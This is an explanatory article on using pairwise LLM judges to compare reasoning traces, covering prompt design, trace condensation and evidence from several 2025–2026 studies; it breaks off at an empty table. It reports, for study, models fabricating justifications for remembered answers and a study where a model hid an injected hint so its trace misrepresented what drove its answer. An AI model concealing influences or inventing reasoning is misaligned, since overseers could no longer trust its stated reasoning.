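# Comparing reasoning traces with pairwise LLM judges: prompts, condensed traces and combined verdicts

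## What it means to compare two reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the text a language model writes while it works on a problem, before its final response. The trace is usually much longer than the response, which is short and addressed to the user. In the trace, the model tries an approach, abandons it, checks a result, and goes back a few steps. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) points out that models usually produce traces without any quality control, so redundant, inconsistent or wrong passages stay in.

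Comparing two reasoning traces means deciding which contains the better reasoning about the same problem. Developers may do this to pick one of sixteen attempts at a problem, to find out which of two versions of a model reasons better, or to produce preference labels for training a reward model, which scores outputs while another model learns. People cannot read traces at the scale this can require. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, for example, holds more than 100,000 pairs of traces, with each trace generated under a limit of 8,192 tokens (word fragments). Developers therefore prompt a second language model, usually called a judge, to evaluate the output of the first.

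### Two traces that both reach 33

One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a problem from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. Three positive numbers x, y and z satisfy

log₂(x/yz) = 1/2, log₂(y/xz) = 1/3, log₂(z/xy) = 1/4.

The task is to write |log₂(x⁴y³z²)| as a fraction m/n in lowest terms and give m + n. Two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, solved it. Zhang and colleagues trained the version that produced trace A with rewards for both correct answers and good reasoning, and the version that produced trace B with a reward for correct answers alone.

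Both traces start by rewriting the equations as x = 2^(1/2)·yz, y = 2^(1/3)·xz and z = 2^(1/4)·xy. In trace A the model then substitutes the first equation into the second. The y cancels, which leaves z = 2^(−5/12), and the third equation gives y = 2^(−3/8) and so x = 2^(−7/24). The logarithm is −25/8, and 25 + 8 = 33.

In trace B the model multiplies the three equations together instead. The left side is then xyz and the right side is 2^(13/12)·(xyz)², because each unknown appears there twice. The model cancels xyz as though each side contained it once and gets 1 = 2^(13/12), which is impossible. It detects the contradiction, attributes it to the approach, and starts again with the substitution used in trace A. From there the two traces are nearly the same, through to the answer of 33.

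Zhang and colleagues prefer trace A. They fault trace B for the false cancelling, the work lost to the restart, and the choice to multiply the equations. The last complaint is unfair. Correct cancelling gives xyz = 2^(−13/12), and multiplying that by x/yz = 2^(1/2) gives x² = 2^(−7/12) directly, which is arguably neater than substitution. They also credit trace A with correct steps throughout, but one of its lines is false. After reaching 33, the model checks its values against the original equations, and in the third check it wrongly equates 2^(5/24) with 2^(1/4), which is 2^(6/24). The error is harmless because the values are right and the model had already given the answer. Trace A still looks better, though by a smaller margin than Zhang and colleagues suggest, and to agree with them a judge has to distinguish a harmless false line from a harmful one.

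Other pairs of traces with matching answers differ more. In a geometry problem from the same collection, a point G lies off a given line. In the weaker trace, the model keeps placing G on the line, runs into contradictions, computes an area of zero, and then states a height of 24 "by solving the equations", which it never solves. The resulting area, 468, is correct. *To Reason or to Fabricate* (Lin, Zhang and Feng, 2026) describes a medical exam question about a child with whooping cough, which asks which medium would grow the bacterium. The model names the wrong bacterium, *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, but picks the right medium, then invents a use for the medium that fits its mistake. Lin and colleagues had earlier trained this model largely on answers without reasoning, so it plausibly remembered the correct option and made up a justification.

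At the other extreme, Zhang and colleagues show two traces for a problem about complex numbers. They find no computational errors in either trace, and prefer one because it has fewer detours and less rechecking.

### What answers, lengths and step scores miss

Checking the final answer is easy and, for mathematics, reliable, but it gives traces A and B the same mark. Zhang and colleagues observe that reinforcement learning that rewards only verified answers treats all traces with the same answer as equal. The reward therefore doesn't favor a derivation over a lucky recovery or a remembered answer.

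Token counts can be a misleading measure of efficiency. The two logarithm traces are roughly equal in length, even though trace A ends by checking its result and trace B uses about as many tokens on a false start with an impossible equation. A shorter trace can also be the worse one, since announcing a height of 24 takes far fewer tokens than deriving it.

Step-by-step scores come closer. A process reward model, which is trained to score the individual steps of a trace, might well mark down the false cancelling in trace B. But the next few steps, which add 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 to get 13/12, are each correct even though the sum is useless. A trace in which the model verifies the same result four times would also consist of valid steps. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that step scores capture little of how distant parts of a trace depend on one another.

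Scoring each step also requires a way to combine the scores into one. If a trace gets its lowest step score, traces A and B both fail, since each has a false line. If it gets the average, one false line among dozens of good ones barely lowers the score.

Traces A and B differ in how their parts fit together and what each part contributes, and seeing this requires reading both in full. The open question is how to ask the judge about these differences.

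### One trace at a time, or two

In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one trace and gives it an absolute score, for example from 1 to 9. In a pairwise judgement, it sees both traces together and decides whether the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. Researchers can also compare two traces by their pointwise scores, choosing the one with the higher score, which lets them test both methods on the same labelled pairs.

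The main argument for comparing traces in pairs is that it needs no calibrated scale. A judge that scores traces one by one has to distinguish a 6 from a 7 consistently across thousands of separate prompts, while a judge that sees both traces only has to find the difference between them. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs for this reason, citing earlier work that found absolute scores hard to calibrate.

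The most detailed recent support comes from Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, who split 350,000 judgements of AI systems' responses into the parts due to the system, the question, the judge and their interactions. With a single judge, he shows, the reliability of pointwise scores can never rise above

σ²(system) / (σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)),

where the first variance reflects real differences between systems and the second reflects judges disagreeing about particular systems. Adding questions does not shrink the second term. On MT-Bench, a widely used set of open-ended questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with a mixed panel of nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones. Pairwise judging raised it to 0.986. The contrast is less stark elsewhere, since on three other question sets the current judges reached pointwise ceilings between 0.83 and 0.93, and the pairwise figure rests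 on only eleven systems. Pairs also brought an order effect, with a system winning 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured agreement with human preferences. On RewardBench, a collection of response pairs with known winners, GPT-4o reached 88.0% accuracy with pointwise scores and 90.5% when it named the better response of two. The gain was larger on the reasoning questions, from 88.0% to 93.6%. Part of the usual weakness of pointwise scoring came from judges outputting whole numbers, which often gave both responses the same score. Averaging all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, recovered much of the lost information. For GPT-4o, this alone raised pointwise accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0%.

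### The case against pairs

Putting two texts side by side draws attention to their differences, relevant or not. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested this on MT-Bench with four open-weight judges of 3 to 72 billion parameters. They noted which response each judge preferred, rewrote the other to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, and repeated the evaluation. The preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise judgements and about 9% of pointwise ones. Large judges were susceptible too, and a 70-billion-parameter judge had the highest flip rate for assertiveness, at 42.5%.

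A second experiment used pairs of responses constructed to follow their instructions equally well. The judges gave both responses the same pointwise score in 85% to 93% of cases, but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. Given what Wang and colleagues found about rounding, pointwise scores may be steady partly because the scale is coarse, and a scale too coarse to reflect a change of tone can also miss a small real improvement. Even so, a judge that almost never calls a tie will pick winners between equally good responses.

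Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found the same readiness to pick a winner in two small OpenAI judges. Their average scores for the competing responses differed by just 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, yet they still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and on average 13.6% of repeated verdicts differed from the majority. The study was small (29 tasks), and its response pairs were deliberately close.

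How much the bias matters depends on the material. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compared pairwise judging with pointwise scoring on an ordinary test set and on one built to deceive, in which the worse response looks more polished but ignores the instruction. Pairwise judging did clearly better on the ordinary set (69.4% against 52.3% for GPT-4o), but pointwise scoring did better on the deceptive set, by 16 points for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4o-mini and only 2 for GPT-4o.

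Jeong and colleagues then read the explanations behind 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with a response but still chose it in the comparison. Their remedy, PREPAIR, has the judge analyse each response alone, then compare the two with both analyses in the prompt. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 68.0% to 78.1% on the deceptive set but lowered it by about three points on the ordinary one.

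A pairwise verdict also can't show how good either trace is in absolute terms, whatever the prompt. The winner may be excellent, or only less bad than the other trace. Deciding whether a trace is good enough, or how much partial credit a solution deserves, requires a score. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) uses pointwise judging for that reason in its work on grading student mathematics.

### The evidence on traces themselves

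These comparisons of the two methods used responses. Lin and colleagues compared the methods on reasoning traces while developing HIPPO, a training method that addresses the failure in their whooping-cough example, where a model recalls an answer and fabricates the reasoning. For each problem, they collected ordinary traces with correct answers and "hinted" traces, which the same model wrote after receiving the answer. A much stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, supplied the reference labels, calling a trace good only if it passed on every dimension of a rubric. Three small judges then tried to recover those labels.

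| Judge | Pointwise accuracy | Pairwise AUROC | Pairwise Precision@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 52.8 | 68.0 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 53.9 | 73.2 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 78.2 | 78.4 | 84.7 |

AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen good trace ranks above a randomly chosen bad one, so random guessing scores 50. Precision@1 is how often the top-ranked trace is good. Lin and colleagues conclude that small judges are dependable when they compare two traces but close to useless when they score each trace on its own.

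The table supports a weaker claim. Accuracy depends on where a judge sets the cutoff between good and bad, whereas AUROC depends only on the ranking. A judge that ranks fairly well but scores everything too generously could therefore score near 50 in the first column and near 70 in the second. Precision@1 also rises with the share of good traces in the pool. Qwen3, the only judge with a respectable pointwise result, scores almost the same either way. The pairs were also easier than most because the judge compared ordinary traces with hinted ones, which Lin and colleagues show widens the gap between good and bad traces. The reference labels are themselves pointwise scores from a bigger judge.

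Wang and colleagues found the opposite for judges of this size, using one measure of accuracy for both methods. The same 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 79.3% on RewardBench with pointwise scores, and at best 74.2% when naming the better of two responses. Two other 7-billion-parameter judges showed the same pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that a judge must be more capable to use the second text as context. They tested responses, so the disagreement with Lin and colleagues remains unresolved for traces. For now, the case for pairwise comparison is strongest when the judge is capable and the traces are similar in quality, and weakest when one trace has the better style but the other has the better argument.

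Zhang and colleagues used a large judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, and built their procedure around pairs. In outline it runs as follows:

1. Choose pairs of traces that solve the same problem and reach the correct answer.
2. Set the dimensions: efficiency and effectiveness, each for the whole trace and for its individual steps.
3. Condense each trace into an outline and a main path.
4. Judge each dimension with its own prompt.
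5. Repeat the judgements, with the traces in both orders.
6. Combine the verdicts into one overall preference.
7. Check that the preference tracks the quality of the reasoning.

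## Choosing which traces to compare and what to compare them on

Developers of a judge first have to decide which traces to pair and which qualities to compare. Zhang and colleagues compared only traces with correct answers, and did so on four dimensions, which limits what the final preference can mean.

### Why both answers must be correct

The answer to the earlier logarithm problem is 33. One model might derive −25/8 correctly, then add 25 and 8 and write 32, while another fills a page with invalid algebra and happens to write 33. A judge that must give a single preference has no obvious way to weigh the first trace's better reasoning against the second's correct answer.

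Zhang and colleagues report that when they included wrong answers in a preliminary analysis, correctness could overshadow the quality of the reasoning and make the verdicts noisy and inconsistent. They give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. Comparing only traces with correct answers prevents correctness from deciding the comparison.

The filter also suits their goal of training a reward model that adds to an automatic answer check instead of duplicating it. In their reinforcement learning runs, a trace with a wrong answer gets no reward however good its reasoning is, so a preference between two wrong traces would have no effect.

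Plenty of bad reasoning still passes. The geometry trace with its unsolved equations and the whooping-cough trace with its invented justification would both pass, though a judge of reasoning ought to catch them.

The filter's main drawback is that it excludes wrong answers, so the method can't show which of two failed attempts came closer or whether a near miss is better than a lucky guess. A developer who wants to know why a model fails would care about both. Hard problems also become rarer in the data, because a problem needs at least two correct traces to yield a pair. The filter also removes long traces that reach the 8,192-token limit before giving an answer.

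Answers are also hard to check in some subjects. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, give the example of chemistry, where reaction equations come in so many formats that reliable rule-based checkers are rare. Zhang and colleagues' dataset covers science as well as mathematics, and they used their judge to check answers as well as compare traces. If the judge mistakenly accepts a wrong answer, the prompt for comparing that trace with another will wrongly state that both answers are correct.

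### What wrong answers could still teach

Traces with wrong answers have some value as training data. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what models learn from preference pairs, which train a model towards a chosen trace and away from a rejected one. They built four training sets from 3,500 mathematics problems: correct traces chosen over wrong ones, correct over correct, wrong over wrong, and wrong over correct. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set.

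Training on each of the four sets raised the model's score on mathematics benchmarks, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Choosing correct over wrong worked best, and wrong over wrong worked worst. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the training signal lies in the quality of the reasoning rather than in the answer. But training helped even when the labels favoured a wrong answer over a correct one, so part of the gain may have little to do with which trace is better.

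Lee and colleagues also cite earlier work that paired two wrong traces and preferred the one with fewer mistakes, which improved models on knowledge puzzles and biography writing. When both traces are wrong, as when both are correct, the judge doesn't have to weigh reasoning against result. A developer interested in failures could therefore run Zhang and colleagues' procedure on wrong traces only, but would have to rewrite the prompts and validate the verdicts again.

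### Sampling the pairs

Zhang and colleagues took 64,000 problems from WebInstruct-verified, a collection of mathematics and science questions with checkable answers. Seven open-weight models from three families attempted each one:

- Qwen3, with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters
- DeepSeek-Distill-Llama, with 8 and 70 billion
- GPT-OSS, with 20 and 120 billion

Each model made four attempts per problem, with enough randomness in the sampling for the attempts to differ. This produced up to 28 traces per problem and almost 1.8 million in total. The later stages used about 180,000 of them in roughly 130,000 comparisons.

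Zhang and colleagues used at most four pairs per problem. Without a cap, easy problems would dominate the data, because a problem that every model solves every time has 28 correct traces and therefore 378 possible pairs.

They don't say how they sampled these pairs. If they drew them at random from 28 correct traces, only 11% would contain two traces by the same model, and 68% would contain traces from different families. The families have recognisable styles. GPT-OSS models often open a step with "need", as in "Need to compute", while the other two families use "therefore" more often. A judge that prefers one style could favour a family of models rather than a way of reasoning. Pairing traces from the same model reduces this risk.

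Mixing strong and weak models also makes the pairs easier to judge. Lee and colleagues had a judge score traces from 1 to 5 on several criteria, including whether each step follows from the last. On that criterion, a 3-billion-parameter model scored on average 0.96 points lower than a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and 2.0 points lower than a 32-billion-parameter model. They did not filter these traces for correctness, so wrong answers probably account for part of the gap. Training on pairs with wider gaps hardly changed results in mathematics, the subject of the training problems, but steadily improved results in science and coding.

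Pairs of traces that differ widely in quality can be useful for training, but they inflate a judge's accuracy in testing, since almost any judge can tell a very good trace from a very bad one. Anyone who reports a judge's accuracy should also report which models wrote the traces in each pair.

### The four dimensions

Zhang and colleagues call their scheme the ME² principle, after its two Ms (macro and micro) and two Es (efficiency and effectiveness). The macro level is the organisation of the whole trace, and the micro level is the quality of its individual steps. Effectiveness means the reasoning is valid, coherent and directed at the problem. Efficiency means the reasoning avoids work and words that don't help solve the problem.

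| Dimension | Question | Good sign | Bad sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-efficiency | Is the trace well organised, without needless branches and checks? | The model drops a failing approach quickly | The model reopens an approach it had already finished |
| Macro-effectiveness | Does the overall argument hold together and serve the problem? | A change of approach comes with a reason | The topic shifts abruptly |
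| Micro-efficiency | Do individual steps avoid repetition and padding? | A step makes a calculation that moves the solution forward | A step restates an equation in other words |
| Micro-effectiveness | Are individual steps valid and consistent? | A substitution follows from earlier lines | A step contains an arithmetic error |

Efficiency in this sense is harder to judge because it allows for checking. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a model differentiates x³eˣ using the definition of the derivative. It reaches the correct result, eˣ(x³ + 3x²), and reviews its steps. It then retakes the limit of one term and finally confirms the result with the product rule. Zhang and colleagues describe both later checks as validating and stabilising the reasoning. The product rule gives independent support, but taking the same limit again adds nothing, and a strict judge could reasonably count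 it against macro-efficiency.

### Other ways to divide up quality

A survey by Jinu Lee and Julia Hockenmaier (2025) sorts the criteria for judging traces into factuality, validity, coherence and utility. Broadly, these cover whether the trace is consistent with the facts, whether its steps are correct, whether they follow from one another, and whether they help reach the answer. Several research groups have built scoring rubrics on this scheme.

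Lee and colleagues' rubric has two parts, logic and brevity. Logic covers four criteria: factuality, choice of strategy, coherence of the steps, and computational precision. Brevity has one, the signal-to-noise ratio. The judge scores each criterion from 1 to 5 and lists the faults it found, such as sign errors, unexplained numbers, or excessive commentary.

*Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also scores traces from 1 to 5, on faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. Its utility criterion covers both correct calculation and an efficient route to the answer. A trace gets a 3 if its useful steps are mixed with "unnecessary ones or calculation errors", so a correct but rambling trace can get the same score as a concise but mistaken one. Criteria of this kind are unsuitable for anyone who wants separate verdicts on efficiency and effectiveness.

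The ME² principle separates the two in principle, and it also distinguishes a badly organised trace from a wordy one, which neither rubric does. Its main weakness is that it has no separate dimension for factuality. Invented facts fall under micro-effectiveness, together with arithmetic errors and inconsistent notation. This works well enough for mathematics, where a false statement usually breaks the argument too. Pathak and colleagues point out that on questions that depend on knowledge, a trace can be coherent and still rest on an invented fact. For medicine or law, it would probably be worth adding a fifth dimension for factuality, even though this requires an extra prompt.

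None of these schemes covers whether a trace reflects what the model relied on. Pathak and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean only that the reasoning is consistent and free of hidden shortcuts. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) use it to mean that what a trace presents as support matches what the model's predictions depend on. They gave a model the answer to a problem, claimed that an expert had endorsed it, and told the model not to mention any of this. The final answer then depended more on parts of the trace that did not logically support it. Measuring this dependence requires the model's internal probabilities, so a judge that reads only the text can't do it.

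### Why a short trace can be inefficient

In the same study, Liu and colleagues give an exact definition of efficiency that differs from brevity. They call it functional efficiency and compute it for a trace in three stages.

1. A language model works out, for each step, the smallest set of earlier steps from which it follows. Steps that lead to the final answer through a chain of such links are answer-reaching, and all others are off-path.
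2. For each step, Liu and colleagues measure how much the model's predictions change when it can see the earlier steps as well as the problem. Call this quantity D, the step's dependence on earlier reasoning. Averaged over many traces, it equals the mutual information between the step and everything before it, given the problem.
3. They add up D over the off-path steps and divide by the total:

inefficiency = D(off-path) / (D(answer-reaching) + D(off-path)).

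The answer-reaching sum includes the final answer. Suppose the dependences of four steps and the answer are 0, 2, 3, 1 and 4, and the third step is a dead end. The inefficiency is 3/10, or 30%. The formula doesn't use token counts, so a short trace scores badly if the model builds much of it on a false lead, and a long trace can score well if its digressions depend little on what came before.

Liu and colleagues tested the measure on Qwen3-30B, a mid-sized open-weight model, by changing the model's instructions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, inefficiency was 35.6% with the ordinary prompt, 17.7% when they told the model to avoid redundant reasoning, and 48.5% when they told it to elaborate on its off-path steps. The measure also moved in the expected directions on two other datasets.

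Their figures also show how far efficiency and length can diverge:

| Dataset | Tokens per response | Share of tokens in off-path steps | Inefficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 392 | 27% | 55.3% |
| MATH | 601 | 23% | 35.6% |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 933 | 18% | 30.7% |

The third column is the average number of off-path tokens divided by the average length. The shortest responses, to questions that require combining several facts, were the least efficient. Off-path steps made up about a quarter of their tokens but more than half of their dependence. The table shows that counting tokens would have given a different result. It doesn't show that short responses are generally worse, because the datasets contain different tasks.

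Fine-tuning produced a similar divergence. After a 4-billion-parameter model learned from its own correct responses to MATH problems, its responses stayed about the same length (654 tokens before and 641 after), but their inefficiency rose from 13.3% to 16.8%. Selecting responses for correctness evidently doesn't favor efficient reasoning.

Liu and colleagues' main finding is that inefficiency had no consistent relationship with correctness. When they removed all off-path steps and had the models answer again, accuracy changed by at most half a percentage point in eight of ten model-dataset combinations. A judge therefore can't infer efficiency from the answer and needs to give a separate verdict on it.

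A text-based judge can't reproduce this measure, because it has no access to the probabilities behind D. It can still approximate the first stage by identifying which steps the answer needs, but it should not apply the definition too literally. The check at the end of trace A and the product-rule check of the derivative both count as off-path, because the answer follows without them. Under the ME² principle, a check that settles a real doubt would earn credit, which seems the better rule when the aim is trustworthy reasoning.

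### Whether judges can keep the dimensions apart

Zhang and colleagues describe the axes of their scheme as orthogonal. This is reasonable as a statement about definitions, since a trace can be well organised but wordy, or concise but wrong. However, a judge's four verdicts may still be correlated, and Zhang and colleagues don't report whether they are.

Their own reading of the logarithm traces raises some doubt. They count the false cancelling in trace B against all four dimensions because it led to a restart (macro-efficiency), showed a poor grasp of the goal (macro-effectiveness), created extra work (micro-efficiency), and was a mathematical error (micro-effectiveness). Each criticism is defensible, but the four verdicts largely reflect one mistake. The criteria also overlap, since the micro-effectiveness prompt also penalises redundant statements.

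Pathak and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score traces from nine models on six benchmarks for faithfulness, coherence, utility and factuality. The first three scores were almost interchangeable, with rank correlations between 0.90 and 0.98. Factuality was more independent, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.61 with the other three. Ranking the models by faithfulness alone gave nearly the same order as using all four scores (a correlation of 0.994).

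A single fault can lower a trace's scores on several criteria. Phi-4-Reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, sometimes solved a problem correctly and then kept repeating itself. For one such trace, on a simple word problem about howling wolves, the judge gave factuality a 5 and each of the other criteria a 2. Repetition mainly makes a trace less efficient, yet the judge scored logical consistency as low as utility.

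These correlations probably overstate the problem for Zhang and colleagues' method. Pathak and colleagues requested all four scores in one prompt, which makes it easy for one impression to influence every score, whereas Zhang and colleagues use a separate prompt for each dimension. Pathak and colleagues' judge also saw the correct answer and scored many traces that had missed it, and a wrong answer could have lowered several scores at once. The correctness filter removes that influence. The published results don't show whether these differences are enough to make the four verdicts distinct.

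Lee and colleagues' data suggest which criteria are most distinct from one another. For each criterion, they selected the 1,000 pairs with the largest difference in score, out of 16,500. The selections for strategy and step coherence shared 87.1% of their pairs, while those for factuality and signal-to-noise shared 28.1%. Two random selections would share about 6%, so even factuality and signal-to-noise are clearly related. Some overlap is likely on any criteria, because the traces came from a strong model and a weak one.

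Strategy and step coherence correspond roughly to macro-effectiveness and micro-effectiveness, so a judge may find it harder to separate macro from micro than efficiency from effectiveness. But Zhang and colleagues show the judge a different condensed version of the trace at each level, which could help.

Developers can check this on their own data by running the four prompts on a few hundred pairs and counting how often any two dimensions produce the same verdict. High agreement alone doesn't prove that the judge is failing to separate the dimensions, because good traces tend to be good in several ways. A sharper test is to take sound traces, add repeated sentences without changing the logic, and compare each padded trace with its original. The efficiency verdicts should favour the original, and the effectiveness verdicts should be ties. If the effectiveness verdicts also favour the original,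 the judge is failing to separate the two dimensions, and any rule for combining the verdicts will count the same fault more than once.

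## Writing a judging prompt for each dimension

A judge that followed Zhang and colleagues' micro-effectiveness prompt exactly would fail that padding test, because the prompt includes an instruction to penalise redundant statements. So whether the four verdicts measure four different things depends partly on the wording of the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues wrote one prompt per dimension, all on the same template. The judge receives outlines of the two traces for the macro dimensions and their main paths for the micro dimensions. The template has six parts:

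1. A task line, with a one-sentence definition of the dimension and the question of which trace is stronger or whether they tie.
2. A statement that both traces reach the correct answer.
3. The problem and the two condensed traces.
4. A list of what to reward and what to penalise.
5. A duty to name at least one concrete strength or weakness of each trace.
6. An output format: a paragraph of one to eight sentences, then a fixed marker followed by "Trace 1", "Trace 2" or "Tie".

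They report no tests of the individual parts, so the evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

### The task line and the correct answers

The definition narrows the question. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) uses a more typical general-purpose prompt, which lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail and leaves the judge to weigh them. On the logarithm problem, "depth" might favour trace B, where the model tries two approaches, while "accuracy" would favour trace A. A judge that only has to decide whether individual steps are valid has less to weigh. Zhang and colleagues ask which trace is "overall stronger" on the dimension, but the task line works without "overall", which invites a general impression rather than a judgment on the one dimension.

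Telling the judge that both answers are correct keeps it from deciding the comparison on the result. By contrast, *J-Zero* (2026) has a prompt for mathematics that tells the judge to work out the answer itself and let correctness dominate, and only then consider how valid and clear the reasoning is. That order makes sense when one answer may be wrong, but correctness can't separate two traces that both reach the right answer.

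Zhang and colleagues correctly tell the judge that both traces "reach the correct final answer", but they also say that both "are already validated as correct", which is a mistake because only the answers were validated. A judge could take this to mean that the steps are correct too, and so be more likely to miss the false line in trace A, even though the micro-effectiveness prompt is meant to assess the steps. A safer wording would be "Both final answers are correct. Individual steps may still be wrong."

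### Rewards, penalties and the guard against brevity

The lists of rewards and penalties turn each definition into specific features a judge can look for. On micro-efficiency, for example, the judge penalises bursts of short, empty steps such as "Let me think", along with hedging, emotional commentary and repeated paraphrases of one equation. It rewards the reuse of earlier results.

Whether such lists help seems to depend on the dimension. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) added a rubric to the prompts of three small Qwen3 judges and tested them on RewardBench. On the reasoning pairs, accuracy changed by +0.2, −2.4 and +1.5 points for the judges with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On the safety pairs, the two larger judges gained 12.9 and 11.2 points, but the smallest lost 3.8. Jayarao and colleagues attribute the safety gains to the task,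 which requires applying a specific policy. Efficiency is similar, because whether a second check of the same limit is diligence or waste is partly a convention that a judge can't work out from knowing mathematics. The list probably matters less for micro-effectiveness, since an arithmetic error is an error under any rubric.

The lists are also the same for every problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment*, had GPT-4o write a separate checklist for each question, based on what made one response better than another. They trained models with rewards for reasoning that covered the checklist, and report that this worked better than using a single global checklist or a generic score for the trace. Their tasks had no single correct answer, so the result may not carry over to mathematics. Still, it suggests adding a line or two about the specific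 problem, such as where a solver is likely to go wrong.

A judge given a list of penalties for wasted work may simply pick the shorter trace. The usual remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length, as the general-purpose prompt above does, but that fits badly with a dimension that is partly about padding. Zhang and colleagues have a better remedy in their macro-efficiency prompt, which tells the judge to count it as "poor process discipline" when verification is "entirely absent where complexity would reasonably call for it". If one trace stops at 33 and another substitutes the values back into the three equations, the first doesn't win merely by stopping. The micro-efficiency prompt has a milder version, a reward for reflections that catch errors or consolidate results.

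A missing check isn't wasted work, so checking could be a separate criterion. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems with images, where "Reflection and Exploration" and "Conciseness and Efficiency" are separate criteria that can have different winners. Efficiency then covers only wasted work, but a trace can win on it just because it has no checks. With only four dimensions, it is better to keep the guard against this in the efficiency prompt, even though efficiency then covers more than wasted work.

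It is weaker than it looks, though, because the same prompt allows checks "only when they shorten or stabilise the plan", and a check at the very end comes too late to shorten anything. The statement about correct answers makes this worse, because once 33 is known to be right, every check that confirmed it looks unnecessary. An extra instruction would help: "Judge a check by what the model had established at that point, not by whether the answer turned out to be right."

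### Reasons before the verdict

A language model writes from left to right, so a judge can use its analysis to reach a decision only if it writes the analysis first. Otherwise, it can only justify a decision it has already made. Jayarao and colleagues measured how much reasoning first can help by running the same Qwen3 judges with thinking mode on and off, showing them every pair in both orders.

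| Judge with 4 billion parameters | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reasoning pairs | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Accuracy, hard chat pairs | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Same verdict after swapping the order, reasoning pairs | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Same verdict after lengthening the worse response, reasoning pairs | 88.3% | 95.1% |

Averaged over the four categories of RewardBench, thinking raised this judge's accuracy by 10.5 points and used 1.8 times the computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt raised it by 4.5 points and used about eight times the computation. On the hard chat pairs, thinking raised the smallest judge's accuracy only from 44.5% to 46.6%, which is still below chance.

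These gains probably overstate how much the format helps Zhang and colleagues. Many of RewardBench's reasoning pairs set a correct solution against a faulty one, so a judge that thinks can solve the problem and check, which doesn't help when both answers are correct. A thinking mode also allows far more text than eight sentences. Zhang and colleagues say all their comparisons used about 3.6 billion tokens. With 130,000 pairs, four dimensions and four runs each, that is at most about 1,700 tokens per verdict, including the prompt and both condensed traces, which left little room for long deliberation.

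Other results suggest that a judge can apply a criterion well without writing out its reasons. Wang and colleagues compared ways of extracting preferences from a judge's probabilities and found that reasoning first can make those probabilities too concentrated, which often lowered accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities over the permitted answers and writes no text. They compared it with three language models that reason before answering, on nine sets of texts with human labels. Of the 27 comparisons, Jev was significantly more accurate in four and significantly less accurate in four. Their test used verdicts on single texts, not pairs of traces.

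Besides improving accuracy, the paragraph lets a person check why trace A won, and it is part of the input when the judge later combines the four verdicts.

Requiring the judge to name a concrete strength or weakness of each trace is meant to make it read both and cite something specific. This can't ensure that the verdict follows from what the judge cites. In most of the wrong verdicts that Jeong and colleagues read, the judge had described the fault correctly and chosen the faulty response anyway. The requirement may also create differences between equally good traces. A judge can meet it by praising one trace for its notation and faulting the other for its layout, which makes a tie look odd. It would be better to have the judge compare the traces on the same point, cite the steps, and then decide whether the difference is large enough to matter.

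### The decision marker

The fixed marker lets a program read the verdict without a second model to interpret the paragraph. It should be identical in all four prompts. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge evaluates a text in one part of its network, shared across tasks, and turns that evaluation into an answer in another part that depends on the output format. If so, changing the format can change the verdict while the evaluation stays the same, and using different markers might create a difference between two dimensions.

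The third option, "Tie", matters more here than in most pairwise judging. The *J-Zero* prompt forbids ties, which gives every pair a usable label. But when two traces differ only in padding, the only correct verdict on effectiveness is a tie, and a judge forced to pick a winner will most likely choose based on the padding.

### Where the prompts mix up the dimensions

The instruction to penalise redundant statements belongs under efficiency. Suppose a model writes x = 2^(1/2)·yz three times in one trace, in slightly different forms that are all true. The repetition doesn't make the steps less valid, but the trace does worse on both micro-efficiency and micro-effectiveness.

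The micro-efficiency prompt includes an instruction to penalise "speculative branches that never resolve back into the main solution", but this can rarely apply. The judge normally can't see such branches because the main path contains only the steps that the final answer descends from. They can survive only inside a longer step or through a mistake in the step graph. A judge looking for them may mistake something else for one.

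Two more of the micro-efficiency instructions concern validity. One tells the judge to reward traces that justify each transition "with explicit math or logic", and the other tells it to penalise conflicting numerical attempts. Both macro-level prompts tell the judge to reward branches whose conclusions are clearly passed on, so a trace with one abandoned branch can lose under both.

Small changes would fix most of this:

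| Dimension | Present instruction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
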